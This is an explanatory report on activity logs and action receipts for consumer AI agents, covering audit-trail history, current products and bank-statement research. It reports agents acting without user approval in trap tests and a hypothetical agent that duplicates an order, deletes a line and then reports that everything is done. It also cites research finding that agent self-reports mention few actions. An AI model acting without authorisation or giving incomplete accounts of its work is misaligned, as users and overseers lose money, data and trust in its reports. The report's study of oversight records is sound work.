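# Activity logs and action receipts for consumer AI agents

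## What are activity logs and action receipts, and what are they for?

An activity log is a list of the things an AI agent has done, which software writes entry by entry while the agent works. An action receipt is a short record of a single action, for the agent's user to read and keep. Both now matter in practice because of consumer agents, which are AI systems that act in a private person's accounts, files or devices on that person's behalf. Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026), whose company, Wajo AI, builds such an agent, describe the industry in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*. Wajo AI's agent writes emails, pays for things and calls businesses while the user is elsewhere, so people notice its mistakes only after it has made them.

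Suppose Ana asks her agent to do four things before she leaves for work: move her dental appointment, email her mother the new time, buy a £40 gift, and update a travel document she shares with friends. The agent moves the appointment and sends the email. The shop's confirmation page is slow to load, so the agent submits the order again, and Ana pays £80 for two identical gifts. While adding the hotel's address to the travel document, the agent also deletes the line with the time of the airport bus. Then it tells Ana that everything is done.

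### Actions and the records of them

An *action* is one step in which an agent reads or changes something outside itself. Checking the dentist's free slots is an action, and so is booking one. A *consequential action* costs money, reaches another person, changes or deletes data, or is hard to undo. Ana's agent took five consequential actions: it booked the new appointment, sent the email, placed the two orders and made the edit.

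An agent carries out each action through a *tool call*, a machine-level request. The language model inside the agent cannot place an order itself. It produces a request that names a tool and fills in the details, and ordinary software around the model, called the runtime, executes the request. Basu's *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes one design in which the model requests the call, the runtime performs it, signs and stores a receipt, and only then passes the result and the receipt's identifier back to the model. Activity logs depend on this division of labour because the runtime can record each call as it executes it, without asking the model to describe what it did.

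*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) traces the word "receipt" through several projects between 2024 and 2026, where it means a signed record that lets a computer check later that a call took place. Figuera's own design stores the type of action, the time and whether the call succeeded. It stores a hash instead of the content. The hash is a short string computed from the content, and it comes out differently if anyone alters that content. Ana could do nothing with a hash, so an action receipt for consumers is more like the slip from a till, though it may well include the identifier of a signed record.

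Other formats present the same actions differently. A *timeline* puts actions from several accounts into one view, arranged by time or task, so Ana would see the actions in her calendar, her email, the shop and the document in one place. A *diff* shows the additions, deletions and changes between two versions of a document. A *notification* alerts the user to an action without the user asking. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) uses *trace* for what many agents display during a task: the planned steps, descriptions of each action, summaries and screenshots.

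### Where the idea came from

Accountants needed such records long before anyone built an agent. IBM's 305 RAMAC, a 1950s accounting computer with a disk memory, could take a customer's order, reduce the stock, print the invoice and charge the account in one uninterrupted run. Each new balance erased the old one. Price Waterhouse's *In-Line Electronic Accounting, Internal Control and Audit Trail*, a booklet the accounting firm wrote for IBM, explained the then new term "audit trail" as the means of tracing a summary figure back to its details. The most direct solution was to have the machine punch a card for every transaction. Clerks could list the cards in a register and then sort them by account, but punching cards slowed the machine down.

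Computer security adopted the term. NIST's *Audit Trails* (1997), a bulletin from the US standards agency, defines an audit trail as a series of records of computer events, used to hold individuals accountable, reconstruct events, detect intruders and analyse problems. An entry should contain the time, the user, the command and the result. It is most useful when it includes the command's details, because knowing that somebody tried to delete a log file is more informative than knowing only that they used the delete command. NIST's glossary now defines an *audit log* as "a chronological record of system activities".

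Two proposals brought the idea to AI agents. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper that OpenAI published in December 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues called for "legibility of agent activity", and in particular for a ledger of actions that the user could read. This was partly because a ledger lets the user see many more actions than approval prompts can, without slowing the agent down much. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) proposed activity logs alongside real-time monitoring and identifiers that reveal when an agent is involved in an interaction. Companies that run agents, and the services those agents use, would hold the logs, mainly so that investigators, regulators and researchers, rather than users, could trace a harm to its source. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) noted that designers can make agents produce detailed records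 automatically, which is an advantage over human assistants.

### Plan, log and self-report

By the time Ana reads the agent's message, there are three accounts of the agent's work that morning. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) distinguishes them for coding agents: the agent's initial plan, the log of its tool calls, and the *self-report*, the closing message in which the agent describes its work. The model writes the plan and the self-report, while the surrounding software records the log as the calls go out.

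Ana's plan had four steps, including one purchase, but her log has two successful order calls, a couple of minutes apart. In its self-report, the agent claims that it moved the appointment, told Ana's mother, bought the gift and updated the document. All four claims are true, but a reader who sees only the self-report cannot discover either mistake.

The plan is weak evidence of what the agent did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw on Lucy Suchman's four-decade-old argument that plans are a resource for action but don't control it, and that people largely reconstruct the appearance of having followed a plan afterwards. A plan is better evidence of how the agent understood the request. If Ana's agent had planned to buy two gifts, it would have misunderstood her. It planned to buy one, so the fault was in the execution, which needs a different remedy.

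The log is the best of the three accounts, but it has gaps. An entry can accurately record a successful edit to the travel document without showing that a line was lost. Only comparing the old text with the new would reveal the loss. In 1997, NIST advised that some applications should capture each record before and after a change, but warned that this could take a lot of computing resources. Figuera has a more basic objection, that the party running the agent usually writes the log too and could alter it. Self-reports are less complete than logs. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the self-reports in 5,851 coding sessions mentioned about one action in eleven.

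### What the software keeps and what it shows

Deciding what to record is separate from deciding what to show. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that one trace rarely serves every audience. Developers need the errors and the full sequence of steps. Auditors need to know which permissions and policies applied. The user needs a clear account of the consequential actions and of what can still be changed. Other people affected by an action, such as a friend relying on Ana's travel document, may need only the part that concerns them and a way to correct it. Shi and DiFranzo recommend separate views of one stored record, linked by an identifier for each action, so Ana might see five lines while a developer sees several hundred.

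A company can redesign a screen later, but the new screen can't display information the software never saved. Price Waterhouse warned the RAMAC's users that an electronic system might not have retained the information needed to answer an unexpected request. If nothing stored the earlier version of the travel document, no screen can show the time of the airport bus.

That argument favors keeping extensive records, but doing so can compromise users' privacy. Chan and colleagues point out that once agents do much of what people used to do themselves, information about the agents is effectively information about their users. The record of Ana's morning, for example, includes her dentist, her mother's email address and her travel dates. Chan and colleagues suggest matching the amount of data to the risk of the activity, and limiting how much detail each party can see and how many records it can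 open.

### Four uses of a record

A person can use a record to notice an error, undo it, settle a dispute about it, and decide how much to delegate next time.

AI agents sometimes act without the user's approval. Olieslagers and colleagues tested them in a simulated world full of traps, such as a request that hints at sending a message without authorising it. Three foundation models with minimal instructions did something the user had not agreed to in 25 to 41 per cent of the trap runs, compared with 6 per cent for Wajo's own product. Wajo has a product to sell, and runs designed to tempt an agent will overstate the rate on ordinary errands, but even a small fraction of that rate would matter to someone who delegates daily. Users also can't count on noticing these actions themselves. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) presented failure scenarios to 73 experienced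 users, who considered the more severe failures harder to notice, though the study did not test whether they actually caught any.

Undoing an error depends on finding it in time. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. They therefore argue that actions the user can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions the user approves first. Shi and DiFranzo add that "undo" should refer to the consequence, not merely the command. Ana can cancel the second order until the shop dispatches it, and she can restore the bus time if an earlier version exists, but a friend who has already printed the document will still have the faulty copy.

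In a dispute, the user needs a record that will convince somebody else. Zhang's *Right to History* (2026) distinguishes between knowing what happened, proving it to third parties, and verifying that the agent stayed within its authority. If the shop refuses a refund because Ana's account placed two orders, she needs her original instruction, which was for one gift, and the times and numbers of both orders. Shi and DiFranzo want the evidence to last long enough for a person to discover the action's effect and respond. They also insist that a log is at most evidence, and that somebody must still be answerable for the action and able to put it right. Of the 63 public papers and documents on agents that they reviewed, 37 clearly described monitoring traces, 2 described recovery, and 1 described a way to contest an action. Companies may have remedies that these documents leave out.

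A log can also help users decide how much to delegate next time. Ana might let the agent keep handling appointments but require it to ask before it pays for anything. According to an established theory of trust in automation, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich take from Lee and See, people rely on a system to the right degree when they have accurate information about its performance, process and purpose. Memory is a poor source of that information. Mittal and colleagues found that their participants' unprompted recollections were an unreliable guide to how often failures occurred, because people forgot many kinds of failure until a concrete scenario reminded them. A log should be more reliable, though the researchers did not test that.

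### Routine review and look-up

People read a record either in *routine review*, which is regular and has no particular problem in mind, or in a *look-up*, because something has gone wrong or a question has come up. NIST made nearly the same distinction between keeping an audit trail to support an organisation's regular operations and keeping it as "a kind of insurance policy" that nobody opens until something like a system failure. Price Waterhouse expected look-ups to happen every day, with managers using the trail far more often than auditors, for example to answer a customer's question.

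People look something up in a record when something outside it prompts them to. Ana will have reason to check on the second gift because a second £40 charge will appear at her bank and a second parcel will arrive at her door. Nothing outside the record will point to the missing line until somebody is standing at the bus stop. Ana could catch it earlier if she reviews the record routinely. But in 2023, Shavit and colleagues doubted that users would always have time to go through an agent's logs, and suggested having a second AI system monitor the first. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that several interviewees wanted a record of the agent's activity to review afterwards, and that 47.7 per cent of survey respondents wanted more transparency about that activity. However, people who want a record may not read it, and software practitioners may not be typical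 of consumers.

Reading a log doesn't guarantee that someone will find the error in it, either. Ana might open her log every evening and assume that the two identical orders are one entry displayed twice. Or she might ignore the log for months, then notice the bank charge and find the duplicate within a minute. Whether people read a log is a separate question from whether reading it helps them find what went wrong, and each needs its own evidence.

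Shi and DiFranzo object that a company offering records in place of earlier safeguards leaves the user to do the checking, often when it is too late to change the outcome. This applies even to a user who reads the records carefully. The strength of the objection depends on the action. It is weak when a receipt reaches Ana while the shop still accepts cancellations, and much stronger when she first opens a log after missing the bus.

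## What do today's consumer agents show about what they did?

OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, two consumer agents that launched in September 2026, both let users watch the work as it happens. Dots also have a list called Recent Activity. A user who comes back hours later needs to know whether such a list includes what the agent read or only what it changed, whether the model or the software around it wrote the entries, and whether the user can search the list, save a copy or undo an action from it. For most products, public accounts cover only some of these points.

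### What the user can see

A Dot is an always-on agent inside ChatGPT, with its own cloud computer and browser. Users can watch its work in progress and redirect it on a screen called Activity View. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports that a Dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps and that users can also reach it through Slack and Microsoft Teams. OpenAI launched Dots for subscribers to its more expensive plans on 29 September, and opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December.

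*OpenAI's Dots* (Voorhees, 2026), a hands-on review for the Apple-focused site MacStories, includes a screenshot of a Dot's Recent Activity list. It is unclear whether each entry covers a whole errand or a single tool call. Ana, whose agent ordered the same gift twice, could spot the duplicate if each order had its own entry, but a single entry for "bought a gift" would hide it.

Muse has a chat thread and a browser that the user can see, running on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). The browser is good evidence while the user is watching, because it shows the shop's actual page rather than the agent's description of it. But people give errands to an agent so that they don't have to watch. It is unknown whether Muse also keeps a list of finished actions.

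Some other products let users inspect finished work. Copilot Studio, which businesses use to build agents, keeps a history of runs. According to Microsoft, users can view a run as a map of the activity or as a transcript, a step-by-step log with reasoning messages and a screenshot for each action. BrowserOS, a smaller product in which agents work in a browser, has a dashboard that shows live cards for running agents above a list of finished sessions, newest first. Clicking a session opens its details. In October, OpenAI added a similar feature to GPT-6 Pro, a ChatGPT model that can split a task among several agents. Users can open a completed task to see what each agent did, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

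These designs group steps under a run, session or task, so the user can ignore the details until something looks wrong. This only works if the top line shows some sign of the problem.

### Reading as well as changes

Dots can review connected apps and run scheduled checks on their own initiative between conversations, as Southern (2026) explains in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*. OpenAI restricts this background research to read-only tools, which should prevent a Dot from sending or buying anything during it.

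OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. The Dot checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. The user can tell from the approval request that the Dot has been looking at past purchases. If the policy had ruled out a refund, the Dot might have had nothing to ask approval for, and the user could have learned about the research only from a log that included what the Dot read. It is unknown whether Recent Activity includes this.

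A security flaw in Muse's Mac app shows that what an agent reads can matter as much as what it spends. *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) describes how malware already running on a user's Mac could capture the token that controls the agent. Patrick Wardle, the researcher who disclosed the flaw, used a compromised session to locate a linked iPhone and start a Bluetooth scan on it. Neither action bought, sent or deleted anything, so a log that recorded only changes would have missed both. Meta fixed the app within a day.

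Columbus also found that companies' security teams had no central view of what Muse could access. Such a view would still not have shown what Muse had opened, which an activity log would record.

Leaving routine reading out of the main list may make sense. An agent that checks an inbox every hour adds 24 entries a day, which would make it harder for Ana to spot two orders.

### Who writes the entries

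OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, now retired, left a record that its model did not write. The agent worked from screenshots of its virtual browser. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, these screenshots and the browsing history stayed in the user's conversation history. The record therefore included pages the agent had only viewed. Because software captured the screenshots, the model could not leave out an inconvenient detail as it might in a summary.

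When the agent needed to log in somewhere, however, it paused and asked the user to take over the browser. To protect passwords, the software captured no screenshots until the user handed back control, so the screenshots would not show anything else the user changed during that time.

Copilot Studio's transcript contains reasoning messages written by the model and screenshots taken by the software. When they conflict, the screenshot shows more reliably what was on the page, but the message may help explain why the agent misread it.

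It is unknown who or what writes the entries in a Dot's Recent Activity. If the model writes them, the list is a self-report, with the omissions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found in such reports, and its tidy layout could make it seem more complete than it is.

### Finding an old entry

Voorhees found that search did not work in the Dot's conversation thread. Each user could have only one Dot, so unrelated errands ended up in the same long conversation. Finding something the Dot had supplied earlier in the day meant scrolling back through it.

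Voorhees coped by moving bigger projects into separate threads in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and leaving the Dot to manage them. Voorhees also put the Dot's written work into a Space, which resembles a simple shared document. Both methods reduce the number of messages in the main thread, but they also split the record across several places, so someone who wants to know when the Dot changed a file may first have to remember where that project was moved.

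One reviewer had this experience during launch week, with the conversation thread rather than the Recent Activity list. No public source establishes whether users can search, filter or export that list, or how long its entries last.

OpenAI kept ChatGPT agent's browsing history and screenshots until the user deleted the conversation, and then removed them from its systems within 90 days. Because these records were attached to a chat, they were easy to lose by accident. If Ana had used that agent and deleted her old chats at the weekend, she would have deleted the screenshots of the second order, perhaps before she noticed the charge at her bank.

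Organisations got less detail than individual users did. OpenAI's Compliance API, which lets organisations retrieve records of their members' ChatGPT use, included conversations with the agent but left out its individual actions. By contrast, Copilot Studio stores the logs by default in Dataverse, Microsoft's business database, where people checking on an agent can use them for auditing and troubleshooting.

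### Approval before, undo after

It is unknown whether users can undo anything from Recent Activity or from the run and session histories in the other products. The controls OpenAI has announced for Dots apply mostly before an action. Custom Rules can block certain actions or require approval for them, and users must always do sensitive tasks, such as changing a password, themselves. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, reports that Plus and Pro subscribers in the US can approve purchases through a feature called ChatGPT Wallet.

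An approval step might have saved Ana £40, depending on what she had to approve. If she had to approve each payment, she would have received a second request when the agent resubmitted the order, and she would probably have wondered why. A single approval for the whole errand would have let both orders through. How Wallet handles a resubmitted order is unknown.

Approval requests can also leave a useful record. In Grok Bot, an agent from xAI, a request that arises from background work expires after about ten minutes. According to xAI, the approval card then shows the word "Expired" and the action does not run. A user who returns later can see that the action did not happen, which a list of completed actions would omit. The card may also offer to allow such actions automatically in future. Accepting adds a rule but does not run the expired action, so the user has to ask again to finish the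 task.

### What changed in November and December

OpenAI tested Dots with some Plus subscribers in November. On 2 December, it extended them to Plus subscribers worldwide and brought them to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. Plus and Pro users also got a redesigned mobile app that day, according to *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (Bonifacic, 2026). *OpenAI Brings Dots to Its $20 ChatGPT Plus Plan* (Levytam, 2026) describes the app as including "a new way to track background tasks", which should make it easier to follow work that is still running. It is not clear whether tasks stay visible once they finish, or whether the redesign fixed the search problem that Voorhees found two months earlier.

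Other recent features could leave evidence of a Dot's work in more places. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots can now sign in to websites with ChatGPT's password manager or 1Password. When a Dot signs in as its user, the website's order history may not show which of them placed an order. Keverenge adds that Dots will soon have their own email addresses. Email sent from those addresses might not appear in the user's sent folder, where most people would look first. Some Dots can also text their users, which creates another conversation to check.

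### Histories that are not logs of the agent's work

ChatGPT has several other screens that a user could mistake for a record of what an agent did. On 25 September, four days before the launch of Dots, OpenAI introduced a security history. It lists sign-ins, sign-outs and changes to security settings such as passkeys and multi-factor authentication, with the time, location and device of each. Some of those details may be approximate or missing. Ana could use it to discover that a stranger had got into her OpenAI account and might be giving instructions to her agent, but she wouldn't find the second gift there because the history doesn't record shop orders.

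A related screen shows where the account is currently signed in. It omits connected apps, where a Dot does much of its work, and it drops sessions that have recently ended, according to OpenAI's *Managing active sessions in ChatGPT*. But a user who doesn't recognise a session can usually end it from the same row, which would be a valuable feature in an activity log.

Computer History, an optional feature of the ChatGPT app for Macs, has perhaps the most misleading name. OpenAI (2026) describes it as a way to bring context from selected apps and websites into ChatGPT and Codex. It records the *user's* activity on a timeline, where the user can inspect or delete items. An agent could use that history in its work, but the history would not show the user what the agent had done.

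### The products compared

"Unknown" in the table means that the public accounts discussed above do not show whether the product has the feature. The makers' own documentation may settle some of these points. OpenAI's *ChatGPT*, an index of help articles, lists guides to setting up a Dot, to its privacy and safety, and to purchases with Wallet. Sheasha's *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026), published by Meta, describes at length how Muse works. "Not checked" means that the comparison does not cover that company's consumer agents, as is the case for Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon and Apple.

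| Product | What the user can see | Is reading included? | Who writes the entries? | Search, filter or export | How long it lasts | Undo from the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Dots | Live Activity View; Recent Activity list | Unknown | Unknown | Search did not work in the conversation thread at launch; unknown for the list | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta Muse | Chat thread; live view of the agent's browser | Visible live in the browser; otherwise unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
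| ChatGPT agent (retired) | Conversation, browsing history and screenshots | Yes, for web pages | Software captured the screenshots | Unknown | Until the user deleted the chat, then up to 90 days on OpenAI's systems | Unknown |
| Microsoft Copilot Studio (for businesses) | Activity map and step-by-step transcript of each run | Unknown | Model writes the reasoning; software captures the screenshots | Unknown | Unknown; stored in Dataverse by default | Unknown |
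| BrowserOS | Live cards; list of finished sessions with details | Live preview shows the current page; otherwise unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Consumer agents from Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon and Apple | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

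## Do people read their bank statements?

Consumer agents are too new for anyone to know whether people will still read the agents' logs in five years. Banks have kept records for their customers for far longer, and economists have used account data to measure how often customers look and what happens to their money afterwards. UK customers in a large 2017 sample checked their accounts roughly every other day. A yearly summary of what their accounts cost them had almost no effect, but a text message that arrived in time to avoid an overdraft charge cut such charges by about a sixth.

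### The layers of a bank record

When Ana pays for lunch by card, the café offers her a receipt. The payment then appears in her banking app's running list, and later in a periodic statement, which usually covers a month. If the payment takes her balance below zero, the bank may also send an alert to her phone. Ana has to choose to open the app or the statement, but the alert reaches her without her doing anything.

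The lines in these lists are short. Stango and Zinman (2011), in *Limited and Varying Consumer Attention*, give an example from a US account, in which the description of a card payment runs together the payment method, the name of a sandwich shop, the branch number and the town. The bank stores the date and amount with it. The line doesn't show what the customer ate, which someone would have to find on the shop's receipt, so it serves partly as a pointer to a fuller record that somebody else holds.

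### How often customers look

*Time to act* (Adams, Grubb and colleagues, 2018), a study for the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, counted log-ins at two large UK banks over six months in 2017, before an experiment on overdraft alerts. Customers opened the mobile app an average of 9 to 19 times a month, depending on the group, and logged in through a browser another 2 to 4 times. The sample left out people whose balance never dropped below £1,000 in those months. It was also younger than the market as a whole and used mobile banking more, so the average customer probably logged in less often.

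A log-in shows that somebody opened the account, but they may only have glanced at the balance or paid a friend. A telephone survey by the same researchers suggests that customers miss or forget much of what their accounts show. The researchers asked them what their bank would charge for a day's overdraft or for a payment that failed for lack of funds. Both banks charged flat fees, but even among customers who had incurred the charge in question within the previous three months, no more than 38 per cent of any group's answers were correct.

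People also check their finances less when the news is bad. *The Ostrich in Us* (Olafsson and Pagel, 2025) used bank data that included log-ins to compare people's attention to their finances with their own past habits. People paid more attention when they had more cash and when income arrived. Their attention dropped abruptly when their balance turned negative, and dropped further as the overdraft grew. If users treat an agent's log the same way, someone who suspects the agent has made a mistake may put off opening it. This is a guess, since a wrong calendar entry is less painful to look at than a debt.

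A small prompt can draw people's attention back to their accounts. Between 2006 and 2008, Stango and Zinman followed 7,448 US bank customers who had given a market research firm access to their accounts. The firm occasionally invited them to take surveys without announcing the topic. Customers who took a survey that mentioned overdrafts were 3.7 percentage points less likely to pay an overdraft fee that month, from a base of 30 per cent. Each such survey also had a smaller effect that lasted up to two years. Customers avoided the fees by making fewer card payments and cancelling recurring ones, rather than by keeping more money in the account.

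Most of these surveys spent only a question or so on overdrafts, and none told customers anything about their own accounts, whose balances they could already check. In one of the surveys, 60 per cent of people who had overdrawn said they had thought there was enough money in their account. The panel was better educated and better off than average, and its members chose whether to take surveys, so the effect may be larger or smaller for other people. But the result is hard to explain unless many customers had been giving their balances too little attention.

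### What summaries and alerts changed

Large UK banks agreed to send customers an annual summary of charges and interest after a 2008 study by the Office of Fair Trading, then the competition regulator. The banks sent each customer's first summary on the anniversary of the account's opening, so some people received theirs months before others for reasons largely unrelated to their finances. Hunt, Kelly and Garavito (2015), in *Message received?*, used these differences in timing to study 500,000 customers of one bank over 30 months, with less detailed data from a second bank as a check.

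Hunt and colleagues found that the summaries did not reduce overdraft charges, change balances or lead customers to switch banks. They did slightly increase the share of customers who moved to a different type of account at the same bank, from seven per cent a year to about eight. Many people seem not to have noticed the summary. The Office of Fair Trading estimated that 58 per cent of account holders had received one, but only 26 per cent of the people in its survey said they had. Hunt and colleagues think the summaries came too rarely and at the wrong time, and did not suggest a clear action.

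This is weaker evidence about ordinary statements than it may seem, because none of these studies observed anyone reading an itemised monthly statement. An annual summary contains only totals, so Ana could not find a duplicate payment in it however carefully she read.

Hunt and colleagues also examined text alerts and mobile apps. Customers who signed up for text alerts then paid 6 per cent less in charges for unarranged overdrafts, meaning borrowing the bank has not agreed in advance. Customers who started using the app paid 8 per cent less. Those who did both paid 24 per cent less, which is more than the two separate effects combined, probably because the alert informs customers about their account and the app lets them move money at once.

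However, these customers had chosen to sign up. Their charges tended to rise in the months before they signed up for text alerts, perhaps because a recent charge had prompted them to do so, and some of the later fall might have happened anyway. Hunt and colleagues controlled for fixed differences between customers and for the months around sign-up, but acknowledge that this only partly solves the problem.

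Later studies avoided this problem by looking at customers whom banks had enrolled automatically. By early 2015, only 3 to 8 per cent of customers had registered themselves for any alert. *Sending out an SMS*, by Caflisch, Grubb and colleagues (2018), studied two banks that enrolled customers automatically and found that charges fell by 21 to 25 per cent. Adams and colleagues then ran randomised trials with more than a million customers. In one trial, the alert told customers that they were using an unarranged overdraft or that a payment was about to fail, and gave a deadline for paying money in. It reduced these charges by 13 to 18 per cent. The final analysis of the experiments, by Grubb, Kelly and colleagues (2024) in a journal article also called *Sending out an SMS*, puts the reduction at 17 to 19 per cent. It estimates that such alerts, including those for arranged overdrafts, would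 save UK customers £170 million to £240 million a year.

Warnings sent earlier, when a customer's balance dropped below £50 or £100, did much less. Adams and colleagues found that they reduced charges by under 5 per cent in one group at one bank and had little or no clear effect elsewhere. These warnings have no deadline, so customers can easily put off acting on them, and they are often false alarms. In data from two banks, customers without an arranged overdraft who fell below £100 went on to overdraw only 12 to 14 per cent of the time. Grubb and colleagues caution that their results do not rule out a worthwhile benefit from early warnings.

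Adams and colleagues found that the alerts with a cut-off time reduced the number of overdrafts lasting beyond the one-day grace period by 8 per cent, partly because more customers cleared their overdraft within the day. Log-ins among customers who received the alerts did not change, so this benefit would not have shown up in a count of how often people open a record.

Alerts are most useful to people who hadn't noticed their overdraft. Caflisch and colleagues found that customers who rarely incurred overdraft charges avoided up to half of them, while heavy users still paid most of theirs. Some heavy users presumably knew about the overdraft but had no money to clear it.

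### How people discover fraud

Fraud is a closer parallel to an agent's mistake than an overdraft is, because someone other than the account holder made the payment. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics asked victims of identity theft in 2014 how they had found out. Forty-five per cent said a financial institution had contacted them about suspicious activity, and 18 per cent said they had noticed fraudulent charges on an account. The most common crime in the survey was misuse of an existing account, such as a credit card or bank account.

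These figures don't show that banks are better than customers at recognising fraud. When a bank phones within the hour, the customer has little chance to find the fraud first, and a survey misses thefts that nobody noticed. Customers who found the charges themselves presumably did so before the bank alerted them, so their reading caught fraud that the bank hadn't yet flagged. The figures are also old, and instant payment notifications may have changed the proportions since.

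### What a late report costs

Under US law, customers who ignore their bank statements can lose money. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, limits customers' losses from unauthorized transfers based on how quickly they report them. A customer whose card is stolen loses at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of learning of the theft. A customer who reports later can lose up to $500, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

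The order of the thefts also affects how much the customer owes. In an example from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers the rule, a thief takes $700 in two transfers and the customer reports late. If the thief took $100 in the first two days and $600 afterwards, the customer can owe $500. If the thief took the $600 first, the customer owes at most $150, because a prompt report could have prevented only the $100 transfer.

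Customers have a separate deadline of 60 days from the date the bank sends a statement to report an unauthorised transfer that appears on it. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Consumer's Liability for Unauthorized Transfers*, a guide for banks, customers who miss this deadline are liable for any further unauthorised transfers between the end of the 60 days and their report, if the bank can show that reporting in time would have prevented them. If the thief had no lost or stolen card, the customer can be liable only for those later transfers.

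Suppose a thief gets the account details of Ben, a customer in Ohio, without taking his card. The thief withdraws $200 on the 20th of every month, starting in February. Ben's bank sends the February statement on 1 March, so his 60 days end on 30 April.

| When Ben reports | Total taken by then | Bank bears | Ben may have to bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April | $600 | $600 | $0 |
| 25 June | $1,000 | $600 | $400 |
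| 25 September | $1,600 | $600 | $1,000 |

Waiting eight weeks after 29 April to report costs Ben $400, and his loss keeps growing by $200 a month because no fixed limit applies. The reporting period starts the day the bank sends the statement, whether or not he opens it. An unopened statement can also count against a customer whose card has gone missing, because the CFPB's official interpretation allows receipt of a statement showing unauthorised transfers to be a factor in deciding whether the customer knew of the loss. Banks must allow a reasonable extension when circumstances such as a hospital stay or extended travel prevent a customer from reporting in time, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, a Federal Reserve guide.

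Cheques come under section 4-406 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states enact in their own versions. New York's version (Justia, *Customer's Duty to Discover and Report Unauthorized Signature or Alteration*, 2022) requires customers to use "reasonable care and promptness" in examining their statements for forged signatures and altered cheques. Under the Hawaii Revised Statutes, a customer who does not report a forgery within one year cannot claim against the bank, however careless the bank was.

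UK regulators have relied less on customers opening their statements. In 2017 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered banks to alert customers while they could still avoid an overdraft charge, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) introduced its own rules in December 2019. The FCA rules require banks to send alerts by text message or by push notification from the banking app. A bank may use another method only if it is about as fast and reliable and the customer has freely chosen it.

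### Is an unread record worth keeping?

Bank customers forget charges they have paid, avoid looking when their finances are bad, and respond to a text message after ignoring a summary. An agent company might conclude from this that it should spend its effort on good notifications and not bother with a complete log.

But most of this research measured overdraft charges, balances and switching between banks. Hunt and colleagues say they could not observe other outcomes, such as complaints. A customer who never reads a statement in an ordinary month may still need it after an unfamiliar payment or a letter from the tax office. In 2021, 67 per cent of US identity-theft victims contacted a credit card company or bank, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics. These conversations go better if the customer and the company can both refer to the same dated list of payments.

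Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Procedures and Consumer Liability Limits for Unauthorized Electronic Fund Transfers* explains that, under Regulation E, a transfer missing from a statement is one of the errors a customer may ask the bank to investigate. For cheques, the Minnesota Statutes require whoever keeps the paid cheques to retain them or be able to supply legible copies for seven years. Customers will rarely ask for a copy of a particular cheque, but nobody can tell in advance which ones they will need.

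But by the time a customer has a reason to look up an old payment, the remedy may have expired. The deadline for forged cheques is one year, while copies are available for seven, so for most of that time a customer could get a copy that proves the forgery and still have no claim against the bank. Ben has a smaller version of the same problem. His statements show all of the thief's withdrawals, but he loses another $200 each month he leaves them unopened.

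Agent companies could use logs the same way, treating an entry as notice and refusing complaints after a fixed period. Shi and DiFranzo worry that records leave users to do the checking, and this rule would make that part of the contract. The banking evidence supports keeping a full record for look-ups and disputes, but it gives little support to a deadline that assumes users have read the record.

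### How an agent's log differs from a statement

Every line on a bank statement has an amount, so Ana can easily scan the amounts and stop at anything large. Most card payments also name a payee, although the Minnesota rule on cheques requires only an item number, an amount and a date. And every payment changes the balance, which Ana has other reasons to watch, so she may notice a large enough error there even if she never reads the line itself.

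Many of an agent's actions lack these features. The email to Ana's mother had a recipient but no amount. The deletion of the bus time from the travel document had neither, and there was no running total that it would have made incorrect. A receipt for such actions needs other details to make a mistake visible.

Bank customers can also rely on memory. They made most of the payments themselves, so a shop they have never visited stands out. Ana was at work while her agent ran its errands, so every entry in its log is equally unfamiliar to her. She has to compare each one with what she asked for, which takes more effort than recognising a payment she made herself.

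Good alerts are also harder to design for agents. A bank's computer can detect exactly when a balance falls below zero. An agent company could detect two identical orders placed within minutes of each other, and a prompt alert might work much like the overdraft alerts, because Ana could still cancel one. But no simple test would show that a deleted line in a document mattered to somebody. If the company sent an alert for every deletion, most would be false alarms, like the warnings about low balances.

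A bank is also separate from both the customer who spends the money and the shop that receives it. The shop keeps its own record of the sale, so the customer can check the bank statement against it. By contrast, the company that runs an agent usually writes the log of that agent's mistakes, which is Figuera's objection.

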